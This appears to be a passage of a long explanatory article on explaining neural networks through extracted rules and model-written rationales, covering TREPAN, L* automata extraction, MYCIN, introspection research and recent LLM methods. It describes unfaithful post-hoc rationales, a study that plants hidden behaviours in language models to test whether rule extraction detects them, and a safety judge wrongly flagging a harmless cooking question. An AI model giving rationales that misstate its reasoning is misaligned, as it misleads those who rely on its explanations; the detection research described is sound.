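# Rule extraction and model-written rationales as explanations of model reasoning

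## What an explanation of a model's decision is, and how it can fail

A neural network is a program that learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. It learns a large set of numbers, and reading them gives a person almost no idea why a particular input led to a particular output. Rule extraction is a family of methods that restate a trained network's behaviour as if-then statements, decision trees or state machines. A newer practice is to have a language model, a network that produces text, write out reasons in ordinary prose. Both kinds of explanation are easier to read than the network itself, but they can seem correct even when they misdescribe it.

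### A heart-disease classifier, explained twice

Take a network that predicts heart disease from a patient's record. It receives a list of numbers (age, the highest heart rate the patient reached in an exercise test, a 1 or 0 for chest pain on exertion, and so on) and passes them through layers of units. As El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) describe in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and computes an activation from it:

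a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant called the bias, and g is a fixed curve. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer outputs one number, which counts as "disease" if it is above some threshold. Training gradually adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error on patients whose diagnosis doctors have already established. Once training stops, the network is a function, so the same record always gives the same output.

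Now a 67-year-old comes in who has chest pain on exertion and whose heart rate peaked at 112. The network's output is "disease". One explanation is a rule:

IF peak heart rate is below 130 THEN disease.

Another is a rationale, a text offered as the reason for the output:

*The patient is 67, has chest pain on exertion and could not get a heart rate above 112. Together these suggest narrowed coronary arteries.*

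A cardiologist would probably prefer the rationale. But if training left a weight of zero on every connection from the chest-pain input, chest pain did not affect the output, and the rationale is a false account of the network even though it is medically reasonable.

If a separate language model wrote that text after seeing the record and the verdict, the error is unsurprising, because that model had no access to the weights of the one that made the diagnosis. If the language model made the diagnosis itself, the text is a self-explanation, and one might hope it would be more accurate. A chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its final answer, can at least influence that answer.

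The rationale is a local explanation because it covers one patient, while a rule set that assigns an output to every possible patient is a global explanation.

### Same outputs, different reasons

A rule set that imitates a network is a surrogate, and there are two obvious ways to score it. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes them as follows, with f_R for the rules, f_N for the network and h for the correct answer, over a set of test cases x:

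fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

Fidelity compares the rules with the network, accuracy compares them with the truth. Ten invented patients are enough to pull the two apart.

| Patient | Age | Chest pain on exertion | Peak heart rate | Network's output | Actual diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | yes | 112 | disease | disease |
| 2 | 63 | yes | 121 | disease | disease |
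| 3 | 55 | yes | 148 | healthy | disease |
| 4 | 49 | yes | 156 | healthy | disease |
| 5 | 70 | no | 118 | disease | disease |
| 6 | 44 | no | 162 | healthy | healthy |
| 7 | 64 | no | 125 | disease | healthy |
| 8 | 58 | no | 151 | healthy | healthy |
| 9 | 72 | no | 109 | disease | healthy |
| 10 | 41 | no | 170 | healthy | healthy |

Rule set A predicts disease for anyone with chest pain on exertion. Out of ten patients, it is right about nine but matches the network's prediction for only five. Rule set B predicts disease for anyone whose heart rate peaked below 130. It matches the network's prediction for all ten, including the four the network gets wrong, so it is right about only six.

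Zhou argues that no extraction method can avoid this conflict between fidelity and accuracy. Wherever the network is wrong, the rules must either copy the error or lose fidelity, so rules with 100% fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy. Which score matters depends on what the rules are for. A clinic that wants a readable diagnostic aid should choose A for its accuracy and ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to know how the network works should choose B for its fidelity, and should treat any accuracy beyond the network's own as a warning sign. Several research teams had reported extracted rules that generalised better than the network they came from. That improvement is useful for diagnosis, but it also shows that the rules don't fully match the network, which is a problem if they were meant to explain it.

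Another problem with B is that rule set C, which predicts disease for anyone over 60, also matches the network on all ten patients. Peak heart rate falls with age, so many real records combine older age with a lower peak heart rate, and fidelity on ordinary patients cannot distinguish B from C. A counterfactual test would change patient 1's age to 45, leave the heart rate at 112 and run the network again. If the output is still "disease", C is wrong.

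The choice between B and C is a question of faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. It treats fidelity as one common test of faithfulness and identifies the assumption behind that test, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. B and C show that this is false over ten patients. It is doubtful even over every possible input, because two sorting programs can return identical lists by different steps. Low fidelity is therefore strong evidence against a surrogate, but high fidelity is only modest evidence in its favour.

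A rationale has no fidelity score because it can't be run on a patient's record to produce a prediction. The usual substitute is simulatability, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version, which they credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim, where people see the input and the explanation but not the model, and guess what the model did. A rationale that ends in "narrowed coronary arteries" reveals the model's output for that patient, so a harder version asks about other patients. A cardiologist who had read the rationale above might well expect "disease" for patients 3 and 4, who have chest pain, and would be wrong both times.

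### MYCIN, where the explanation was the program

Explaining a program's decision was once much easier. MYCIN, a medical expert system built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on infectious diseases using rules its builders had collected from human experts. Under one of them, Rule 009, an organism that is round and negative on a standard staining test is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8. The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could settle the identity and looked for the facts each rule needed, asking the doctor where necessary.

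*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a program asks a doctor whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor can reply by typing WHY. The program then prints its current goal (finding the organism's category), the three facts it has already established about the organism, and the rule it is trying to apply, Rule 037. Under this rule, if the patient did *not* catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. If the doctor types WHY again, the program explains why it needs the category. The doctor can also type HOW to see how the program established a fact. When asked about the result of the staining test, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

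MYCIN generated its explanations from a record of what it had run, so no one had to write them in advance. It kept a tree of every goal it had pursued, with the rules it had tried for each, whether they succeeded and, if not, which clause had failed. Its builders had built the rules from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule on demand. The feature began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective on the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group then noticed that the same display in English would partly justify MYCIN's question to a physician.

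The match between explanation and computation was not quite perfect. Scott and colleagues wrote the knowledge of how the program chose and applied rules into the explanation routines by hand, and did not try to have the program read it from the code. Changing the code without updating the routines, or the reverse, would therefore have made the explanations false. The rules themselves were explained faithfully without any extra work.

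MYCIN's rule traces were not enough for teaching, because a trace can show faithfully why a program reached its conclusion and still leave out why the conclusion is sound. Clancey describes this problem in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, after trying to use MYCIN's rules to instruct medical students. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight, but the system did not contain the reason, which is that the antibiotic settles in developing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth. The order in which MYCIN considered hypotheses often came from the order in which someone had typed in the rules. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they themselves followed, the physicians very often could not.

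### Networks that nobody wrote

People wrote all of MYCIN's rules in terms they already used, so a record of its computation was readable without translation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that with a neural network, people specify how the model learns but not what it learns. A trace of the heart-disease network would list every multiplication and be as faithful as MYCIN's, but its lines need not correspond to "low heart rate" or any other concept a doctor uses, because a network can spread one concept over many units. Making the trace readable therefore requires translating it, and the translation can be inaccurate.

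By the mid-1990s there were enough methods for translating neural networks into rules to need classifying. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) argued that networks might never realise their full potential without some ability to explain their decisions. Their classification of the methods is still the standard one, and its best-known division is by how much of the network's internal structure a method uses.

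*Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record the outputs and learn rules from the pairs. The TREPAN algorithm, which Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, grows a decision tree this way. *Decompositional* methods look inside the network for the combinations of inputs that switch on each hidden or output unit. They write a rule for each unit and chain these into rules that lead from the patient's record to the diagnosis. Andrews and colleagues used the term *eclectic* for mixed methods, which examine the units but write rules directly from inputs to outputs.

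The choice of method affects what kind of error to expect. A pedagogical method uses only the model's outputs, so it can return C when the correct answer is B unless its queries include some unusual patients. A decompositional method starts from the weights, which determine the model's decisions. But El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that such methods assume that each unit's activation is discrete after training, effectively on or off. If a unit's activation is often in between, the rule extracted for it is an approximation from the start.

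### Reasons people give for their own choices

A model-written rationale is text that the model produces when asked to explain its decision, without using either procedure. People explain their own decisions in much the same way, and psychologists have found reasons to doubt those explanations.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the interviewers raised it directly.

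Another experiment had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later name a detergent, among other things. Across eight such cues, having learned the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the target answer (Tide, in this case) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. Some of them may have been right. If 10% would have given the target answer anyway, the cue made no difference for roughly half of those who gave it. The experiment therefore shows that some students were wrong about their reasons, but it can't identify which ones.

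Norman Maier's 1931 experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, is harder to dismiss. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they had tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some had earlier seen a decoy hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had found didn't help. All of these participants credited the decoy and denied that the real hint had mattered.

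Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about the causes of their behaviour often consult common-sense theories about what usually causes what, rather than looking inward, and report whichever cause seems to fit. The best evidence is that outsiders make the same mistakes. In Bibb Latané and John Darley's studies of bystanders, people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, but insisted that the others had made no difference. People who only heard the experiments described also predicted no difference. On this account, a report is correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one, and the same process produces both correct and incorrect reports.

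How far this generalises is disputed. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article, though heavily cited, had produced no continuing programme of experiments. A philosophical critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics who cite the stocking experiment misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about.

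None of this is evidence about language models, but the same failure is easy to build into a machine. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations. Training pushes the generator towards reasons that a person would find fitting, but does not tie those reasons to the computation behind the decision. The generator is therefore likely to produce post-hoc rationalisations, which justify an answer that the model reached in some other way.

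Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgements of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanations does not measure faithfulness either. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked. A false explanation can do serious harm when someone acts on the stated reasons themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but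 false account of why.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against requiring explanations to be perfectly faithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and over which range of inputs. Rule set B might describe the heart-disease network well for most patients but badly for those on beta blockers, drugs that hold the heart rate down. A hospital that knew this could still use the rules for everyone else.

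## Learning a rule set by questioning the model

A trained network gives an output for any record, even an invented one. A hospital with a few hundred real patients can therefore run its network on thousands of invented patients, chosen to fill gaps in the real data. Pedagogical methods learn rules from the network's outputs on such records. Their literature calls the network an *oracle* and each input a *query*.

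### Growing a decision tree from queries

A decision tree tests a condition at each branching point, or node, and ends each path in a leaf that holds a prediction. When a standard program such as C4.5 grows a tree from patients' records and diagnoses, each split divides the patients into smaller groups, so the program chooses the lower tests using data from very few patients.

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, avoids this shortage. It first runs the network on every training patient and replaces the doctors' diagnoses with the network's outputs, so that the tree learns to predict the network rather than the disease. It then generates more patients where it needs them. For example, if one path of the tree already requires a peak heart rate below 130 and an age over 60, TREPAN generates patients who meet both conditions before choosing the next test on that path. It draws each feature's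 value at random from its distribution in the training data and has the network classify the resulting patients. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 patients, real and generated, before every split. The heart-disease data contains only 303 real patients, so most of those considered were generated, even at the first node.

TREPAN draws each value independently, so it will produce some 45-year-olds with a peak heart rate of 112. The model's predictions for these patients can distinguish rule set B (heart rate below 130) from rule set C (age over 60). But TREPAN also produces patients no clinic will see, and the tree may use some of its nodes on them.

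Most tree programs finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN always expands the node where a further split could improve fidelity the most, which it estimates as

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the share of patients who arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is how often the tree currently agrees with the network about them. A node that 40% of patients reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04. A node that only 10% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.05 and goes first.

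The tests can be *m-of-n* conditions, which hold when at least m out of n listed statements are true. For example, "at least 2 of: chest pain on exertion, peak heart rate below 130, age over 60" replaces three separate two-part rules. TREPAN builds these tests greedily, starting with the best single statement and repeatedly trying to add another, either keeping m the same or raising it by one.

The algorithm makes a node a leaf once there is strong evidence that the network gives nearly all cases reaching it the same output. With Craven and Shavlik's settings, the chance that the most common output accounts for less than 95% of those cases must be below 5%. They also capped each tree at 15 internal nodes to keep it readable.

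They tested TREPAN on heart disease data, the voting records of members of the US Congress, and two DNA problems. One DNA problem was to recognise regions that code for proteins, and the other was to recognise promoters, the stretches where a cell starts reading a gene. The last column of the table is derived from the numbers in their paper but does not appear there.

| Data | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity | Share of network's errors the TREPAN tree repeats |
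|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |

On heart disease the extracted tree was almost 11 percentage points more accurate than the tree C4.5 learned from the data alone, and it was smaller, with 11.8 internal nodes on average against 17.5. (It was not quite as easy to read as that suggests, because m-of-n tests are longer. Counting every condition, it had 20.8 against 17.5.)

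The promoter row is odd because the tree agrees with the correct answers more often than with the network it is supposed to imitate. With two classes, exactly one of the tree and the network is right whenever they disagree, which happens on 14.3% of the promoter cases. The network is 3 points more accurate, so the network alone is right on about 8.65% of all cases and the tree alone on about 5.65%. Since the network is wrong on 9.4% of cases, the tree gives the correct answer on about three fifths of the network's errors and repeats the rest.

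A surrogate's accuracy exceeds its fidelity exactly when it corrects more of the model's errors than it repeats. A tree that does this is a poor guide to why the network goes wrong. A biologist who classified every promoter sequence correctly, without ever seeing the network, would agree with it 90.6% of the time, more often than the tree extracted from it does. The same holds, by a smaller margin, for protein-coding DNA. On heart disease, the tree repeats nine in ten of the network's errors, which is much better evidence that it has captured something about the network and not just about heart disease.

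### State machines for networks that read sequences

TREPAN needs a fixed set of columns, such as age and peak heart rate. A network that reads sequences of any length, such as heartbeat recordings, has no such columns. The usual surrogate for this kind of network is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states. It starts in one state, moves to another or stays put with each symbol it reads, and gives an output that depends only on its final state.

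Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a finite-state machine from two types of query. A *membership query* gives the oracle a sequence and gets back the output for that sequence. An *equivalence query* proposes a complete machine, and the oracle either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the proposed machine is wrong.

For example, a network might read a recording of heartbeats, each marked N for normal or X for abnormal, and output "alarm" or "quiet". The L* algorithm first tries the empty recording, then the one-beat recordings N and X.

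| Recording | Network's output |
|---|---|
| (empty) | quiet |
| N | quiet |
| X | alarm |
| XN | alarm |
| XX | alarm |

The recording N behaves like the empty one, so for now it needs no state of its own. X behaves differently, so it becomes a second state, and the algorithm tries its extensions XN and XX. Both behave like X, so every extension now leads to a known state. L* can then propose a machine that stays in "quiet" until an X arrives, then moves to "alarm" and remains there. Written as a rule, this machine is "IF the recording contains an abnormal beat THEN alarm".

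If the network does work that way, the oracle confirms the machine and the algorithm stops. But if the network goes quiet again after three normal beats in a row, the oracle returns XNNN as a counterexample. L* then adds endings to its table and also compares recordings by what happens after those endings. The ending NN separates X from XN, because XNN still gives an alarm and XNNN does not. The same counterexample refutes the resulting three-state machine, and the ending N then separates XN from XNN. The final machine has four states, one for "quiet" and three that count the normal beats since the last abnormal one.

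A theorem by Myhill and Nerode, set out in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025), explains why this works. Two beginnings can share a state if and only if every possible ending gives the same output after both. A finite automaton exists exactly when this rule sorts all beginnings into finitely many groups. L* finds the smallest correct automaton in time polynomial in the automaton's size and the total length of the counterexamples.

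Running a neural network answers a membership query, but the network cannot answer an equivalence query. No one can check infinitely many inputs, and testing random ones is a slow way to find a mistake when the proposed machine is nearly right. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) instead use the network's internal states. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state vector, after each. They divide the space of possible state vectors into regions and treat each region as a state of a second, rougher machine. Then they step through this machine and the one L* proposed in parallel, looking for a conflict.

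In some conflicts, the walk passes a recording on which the proposed machine and the network give different outputs, and that recording is the counterexample. In others, two recordings land in the same region although L* assigns them to different states. Some ending must lead the proposed machine to different outputs from those two states, so the method attaches it to both recordings and runs the network on the results. If the network's output differs from the proposed machine's on either extended recording, L* gets that recording as a counterexample. If the outputs match on both, the region contains recordings that the network treats differently, and the method splits the region.

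Every counterexample from this procedure is genuine, so every state in the extracted machine exists because of something the network did. The procedure can still confirm a wrong machine. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which uses the proof-checking language Lean, separates these two properties. It requires the oracle to return only genuine counterexamples, and makes the additional assumption that the oracle confirms only correct machines. Weiss and colleagues' method meets the requirement but cannot guarantee that the assumption holds.

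The questioning method worked well on simple networks. On the Tomita grammars, seven small languages that serve as a standard benchmark, it recovered the right machine for each language in under two seconds. For networks that had learned random ten-state machines, nearly all the extracted machines had ten or eleven states, and they matched the networks on about 99.9% of sequences 1,000 symbols long. An earlier method, which cuts every dimension of the state vector into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states on the same networks and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

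The failed extractions are more interesting. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on both its 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the extraction found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 400 seconds, it had still not produced a usable automaton. The best candidate had 134 states and did barely better than chance on the training data. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. The attempt produced no explanation, but it did show that, despite the perfect test score, the obvious explanation (that the network checks for a valid address) was false.

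### Extending the method to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, process a whole sequence at once and have no state vector that they update symbol by symbol. Two groups tried to work around this in 2024.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, first trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer's outputs and final internal representation, then applied Weiss and colleagues' method to that network. They tested 16 formal languages. On the 11 that the transformer had learned, the extracted automaton agreed with it on 95% to 100% of sequences. On four of the five it had failed to learn, agreement was between 69% and 76%, and the automata could have around 30 states, many more than the languages required. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer had memorised patterns instead of finding the rule.

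The remaining language was Parity, where the task is to tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. The extracted automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.6% of sequences, but the recurrent network it was extracted from agreed with the transformer on only 49.9%, so the automaton's high agreement can't have come from that network. Perhaps the transformer was giving almost the same answer to every sequence, which a trivial automaton could match by luck.

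Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that an automaton extracted through an intermediate network reflects that network and not the transformer. They instead use the transformer's own activations just before its output layer as the state vector. They also extract Moore machines, which can attach any label to a state, not just "accept" or "reject". They did three training runs for each of seven languages and recovered the intended machine in 19 of the 21 runs.

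Two of those 19 were for Parity, and they show that a successful extraction can still mislead. The transformers were trained on sequences of 32 symbols. On sequences of 100, they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and near the end they did no better than chance. The extracted machine was the textbook Parity machine, so it predicted the transformers' outputs on short sequences but was useless for long ones. Adriaensen and Maene trained other transformers only on valid sequences. Those that had seen only strings of ones learned to accept everything, and scored 0% late in the test sequences. In this case the extracted machine predicted the transformers' outputs perfectly, because it also lacked a "reject" state.

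### Language models and the missing columns

A formal language has an alphabet of a few symbols, but a prompt to a large language model can be any text, and a rule about its exact words would hardly ever apply twice. Anyone extracting rules must therefore first decide what a rule may mention. The search can then find only conditions that can be expressed in those terms.

*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) gets the vocabulary for its rules from the model under study. Its method, RuleSHAP, has the model rate thousands of topics from 1 to 5 on eleven properties, including how common, controversial, technical and positive they are. It then prompts the model to explain each topic and scores the explanations on length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity, with three further scores from a language model judge. The ratings and scores form a table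 of numbers, which ordinary rule extraction can use.

RuleSHAP first estimates how much each property matters using *Shapley values*, which average the change a property makes to the output over many combinations of the other properties. It then grows many small decision trees, favouring the properties that matter most, and turns every path through a tree into a candidate rule. Finally, it fits a weighted sum of the rules to the output score, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero and is lighter for rules about important properties. It lists the rules with the largest weights first.

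TREPAN could create a record for a 45-year-old with a peak heart rate of 112 and run the network on it, but RuleSHAP has no comparable way to turn "commonality 2, positivity 5, controversy 1" back into a topic, which weakens the method. When the Shapley calculation needs a combination like that, RuleSHAP uses the result for the most similar topic it already has instead of querying the model again.

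Sovrano tested whether the rules were right by planting behaviours in five models from OpenAI and Meta, the newest from 2024. A wrapper around each model added a hidden instruction whenever a topic's scores met some condition. The simplest version gave all but the most common topics a one-sentence explanation. Another gave several paragraphs to uncommon topics with moderate or high positivity, and also gave the most positive of these a negative slant. The hardest version added convoluted language for topics that scored 1, 3 or 5 on interdisciplinarity, but not 2 or 4. Pairing each condition with the scores it should affect gave 14 rules to find.

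On average, the top-ranked RuleSHAP rule exactly matched the planted one in 57% of cases, compared with 31% for RuleFit, the older method RuleSHAP builds on, and 0% for single decision trees. RuleSHAP's match rate ranged from 36% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 79% on GPT-4o, and it fell to 40% for the hardest conditions. Most misses were close, with the right output score but a wrong property or threshold.

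The gap between the two methods almost disappeared when Sovrano measured whether the top rule picked out the same topics as the planted condition. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, RuleSHAP scored 0.76 and RuleFit 0.75. RuleFit's rules often picked out the right topics while describing the condition wrongly, as C did with the heart patients.

This test is also easier than a real audit. The planted conditions used the same scores that RuleSHAP searches, so the method already had the terms it needed to express them, and the behaviour came from the wrapper rather than from anything the model had learned. Even so, the method returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, which is too many for anyone to read in full.

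Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on models with no planted behaviour and found, for example, that GPT-4o writes more simply about common topics. With Llama 3.1 8B, rules from one set of topics predicted the direction of the effect on new topics 97% of the time. The regularities seem to be real, but the properties listed in the rules may not be their causes. Sovrano recommends treating the rules as hypotheses for an auditor to check with counterfactual tests. Sovrano and two colleagues have since tried to tie rules to individual neurons, in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026).

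### Rules for a model that judges

Companies increasingly use one language model to screen the inputs and outputs of another, for instance to flag harmful requests. Even the people who deploy such a screening model, or judge, are often unsure what it classifies as harmful. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extract a judge's policy and express it in concepts proposed by a separate language model.

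The first algorithm, CLoVE, explains a single verdict. For example, a judge wrongly flagged the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. The second model suggests concepts that would support each possible verdict. Separately, an established technique called LIME removes words from the question to see which ones affect the judge's verdict. A language model then discards any concept that those words do not support. The remaining concepts form the explanation: harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and the genuine inquiry.

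Whoever wrote the judge's criteria can use the DESPITE half to identify which exception to add. The verification is weaker than Gajcin and colleagues suggest when they describe the surviving concepts as causally sufficient to flip the verdict. The procedure never removes a concept from the prompt and reruns the judge. It only uses a language model to check that each concept fits some influential words.

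The second algorithm, GloVE, merges thousands of such explanations into one policy. It groups similar concepts, has a language model propose common labels for each group, and keeps the label entailed by the most concepts in the group, as estimated by a separate tool. Merging preserves the links between BECAUSE and DESPITE concepts, so the final rules have the form "harmful IF weapons request DESPITE video game".

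Gajcin and colleagues tested the policies on two judges and seven collections of prompts, with GELPE, which builds a decision tree over single words, as the baseline. For IBM's Granite Guardian, GloVE's fidelity ranged from 71% to 98% and was never lower than GELPE's. For Meta's LlamaGuard, it ranged from 57% to 97%, and GELPE's was higher on five of the seven collections. The highest figures need some caution because every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests is harmful, so the single rule "everything is harmful" would match a competent judge almost perfectly. XSTest mixes dangerous prompts with safe ones that only sound dangerous, and GloVE's fidelity there was 74% for one judge and 60% for the other.

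Checking the merged labels raised fidelity to Granite Guardian on six of the seven collections, on one of them from 5% to 88%. For LlamaGuard, it raised fidelity on some collections and lowered it on others.

Gajcin and colleagues also tested simulatability by showing eighteen employees of their organisation either GloVE's or GELPE's explanations and asking them to predict the judge's verdict on ten prompts from XSTest. The GloVE group got 60% right and the GELPE group 58%, where guessing would have scored about 50%. The difference between the groups wasn't significant, and amounts to about two predictions out of ninety if they were equal in size. The study can't show that either kind of explanation helped, because there was no group without explanations. Participants nevertheless rated GloVE's explanations as more useful. The researchers accept that people struggled to understand the policies,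 and they see a trade-off between faithfulness and readability.

### Rules over retrieved documents

Many systems look up documents and add them to the model's prompt before answering, which is known as *retrieval-augmented generation*. Rules about these systems can use a much simpler vocabulary, because each document is either in the prompt or not. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) states its rules only in terms of which documents are in the prompt.

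In one example, a medical chatbot plays down rehabilitation as a treatment for Long COVID, contrary to the clinical evidence. The system has retrieved five documents for one question, and the extracted rule is that the answer contradicts the evidence whenever documents 2 and 4 are both in the prompt. Neither document is enough by itself. The user can then take the two documents to a medical expert.

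Anchors, a method for explaining single predictions, accepts rules that hold with high probability. Rorseth and colleagues require a *retention rule* to hold for every combination of documents that includes the ones it names, so a rule naming documents 2 and 4 must hold for eight combinations. An *omission rule* must hold for every combination that leaves out the documents it names. A second language model or a simple text comparison checks whether each answer meets the condition of interest.

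The search starts with all the documents and removes them one at a time. If a combination fails the condition, the algorithm skips every smaller set inside it, because a retention rule built on any of those sets would also have to cover the combination that failed. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations. On questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two documents, the search needed about 500 runs of the model to find every retention rule and about 250 to find every omission rule. The number of runs can still double with each added document, and the paper gives a practical limit of about ten documents.

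Within that limit, the method has an advantage over every other one in this section. It changes the real input, runs the real model, and keeps a rule only if no combination contradicts it, so the result doesn't depend on a sample. B and C could both pass this search only if they were equally true. However, the guarantee covers only one question and one set of documents, and it assumes that the model gives the same answer each time. *RUBEN* (2026), which presents a follow-up tool, warns that randomness in the model or the judge can change the rules from one run to the next.

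Rorseth and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They took the majority verdict from up to ten answers per prompt, and the number of answers barely changed the results. They also compared the extracted rules with the rules expected if each model needed both key documents to answer correctly. They found nearly all the expected retention rules, but also many unexpected ones, in which a model answered correctly without a key document.

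The unexpected rules count as false positives in the paper's scoring, but most of them were probably true of the models. For example, a model could answer whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first without the document that gives the Beastie Boys' founding date, because a supposedly irrelevant document mentioned when the Beastie Boys' early songs were released. In other cases, the models did not follow the instruction to rely on the documents and guessed correctly, perhaps because they had seen the same Wikipedia articles in training.

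## Reading rules out of weights and activations

The heart-disease network's weights show whether it uses age or peak heart rate, because an input can affect the output only through them. Querying the network may not reveal this. Decompositional methods usually read the weights one unit at a time.

### One unit and its incoming links

Suppose that four yes-or-no inputs feed a hidden unit in the heart-disease network.

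| Letter | Input | Weight of the link |
|---|---|---|
| B | Chest pain on exertion | 2 |
| C | Peak heart rate below 130 | 2 |
| D | Age over 60 | 2 |
| E | Takes beta blockers | −2 |

The unit's activation rises from 0 towards 1 as the weighted sum passes a threshold, which is 3 in this example. A threshold of 3 is the same as a bias of −3. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) assumes that every unit in a trained network is almost fully on or almost fully off. Each link then contributes either its whole weight or nothing, so we can work out when a unit is on by adding up weights.

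Their SUBSET algorithm, a version of methods that other researchers had published a few years earlier, looks for sets of conditions that put the sum above the threshold whatever the remaining inputs are. No single condition is enough here. B and C together give 4, but a patient on beta blockers would bring that down to 2, so the rule also needs "not E". B, C and D together give 6, which stays above 3 even with beta blockers. SUBSET ends up with four rules:

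- IF B and C and not E THEN the unit is on.
- IF B and D and not E THEN the unit is on.
- IF C and D and not E THEN the unit is on.
- IF B and C and D THEN the unit is on.

It does the same for every hidden and output unit, then chains the rules together.

A unit with n incoming links has 2ⁿ subsets of links to check, which is 16 for four links, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. Practical versions therefore limit the search. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, whose 1988 network made medical diagnoses, allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for just one of the network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik instead limited the number of rules per unit, and got about 300 rules for each network they studied.

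### Counting conditions instead of listing them

The four rules above have something in common that is hard to see when they are written out. All four links are equally strong, so it doesn't matter which conditions hold, only how many. One rule replaces all four:

IF 3 of {B, C, D, not E} THEN the unit is on.

TREPAN also uses this m-of-n form. The reduction can be much larger. The condition "exactly two of these six" takes 15 rules of six conditions each when written out in full, but only one line as "at least 2 of the six, and not at least 3".

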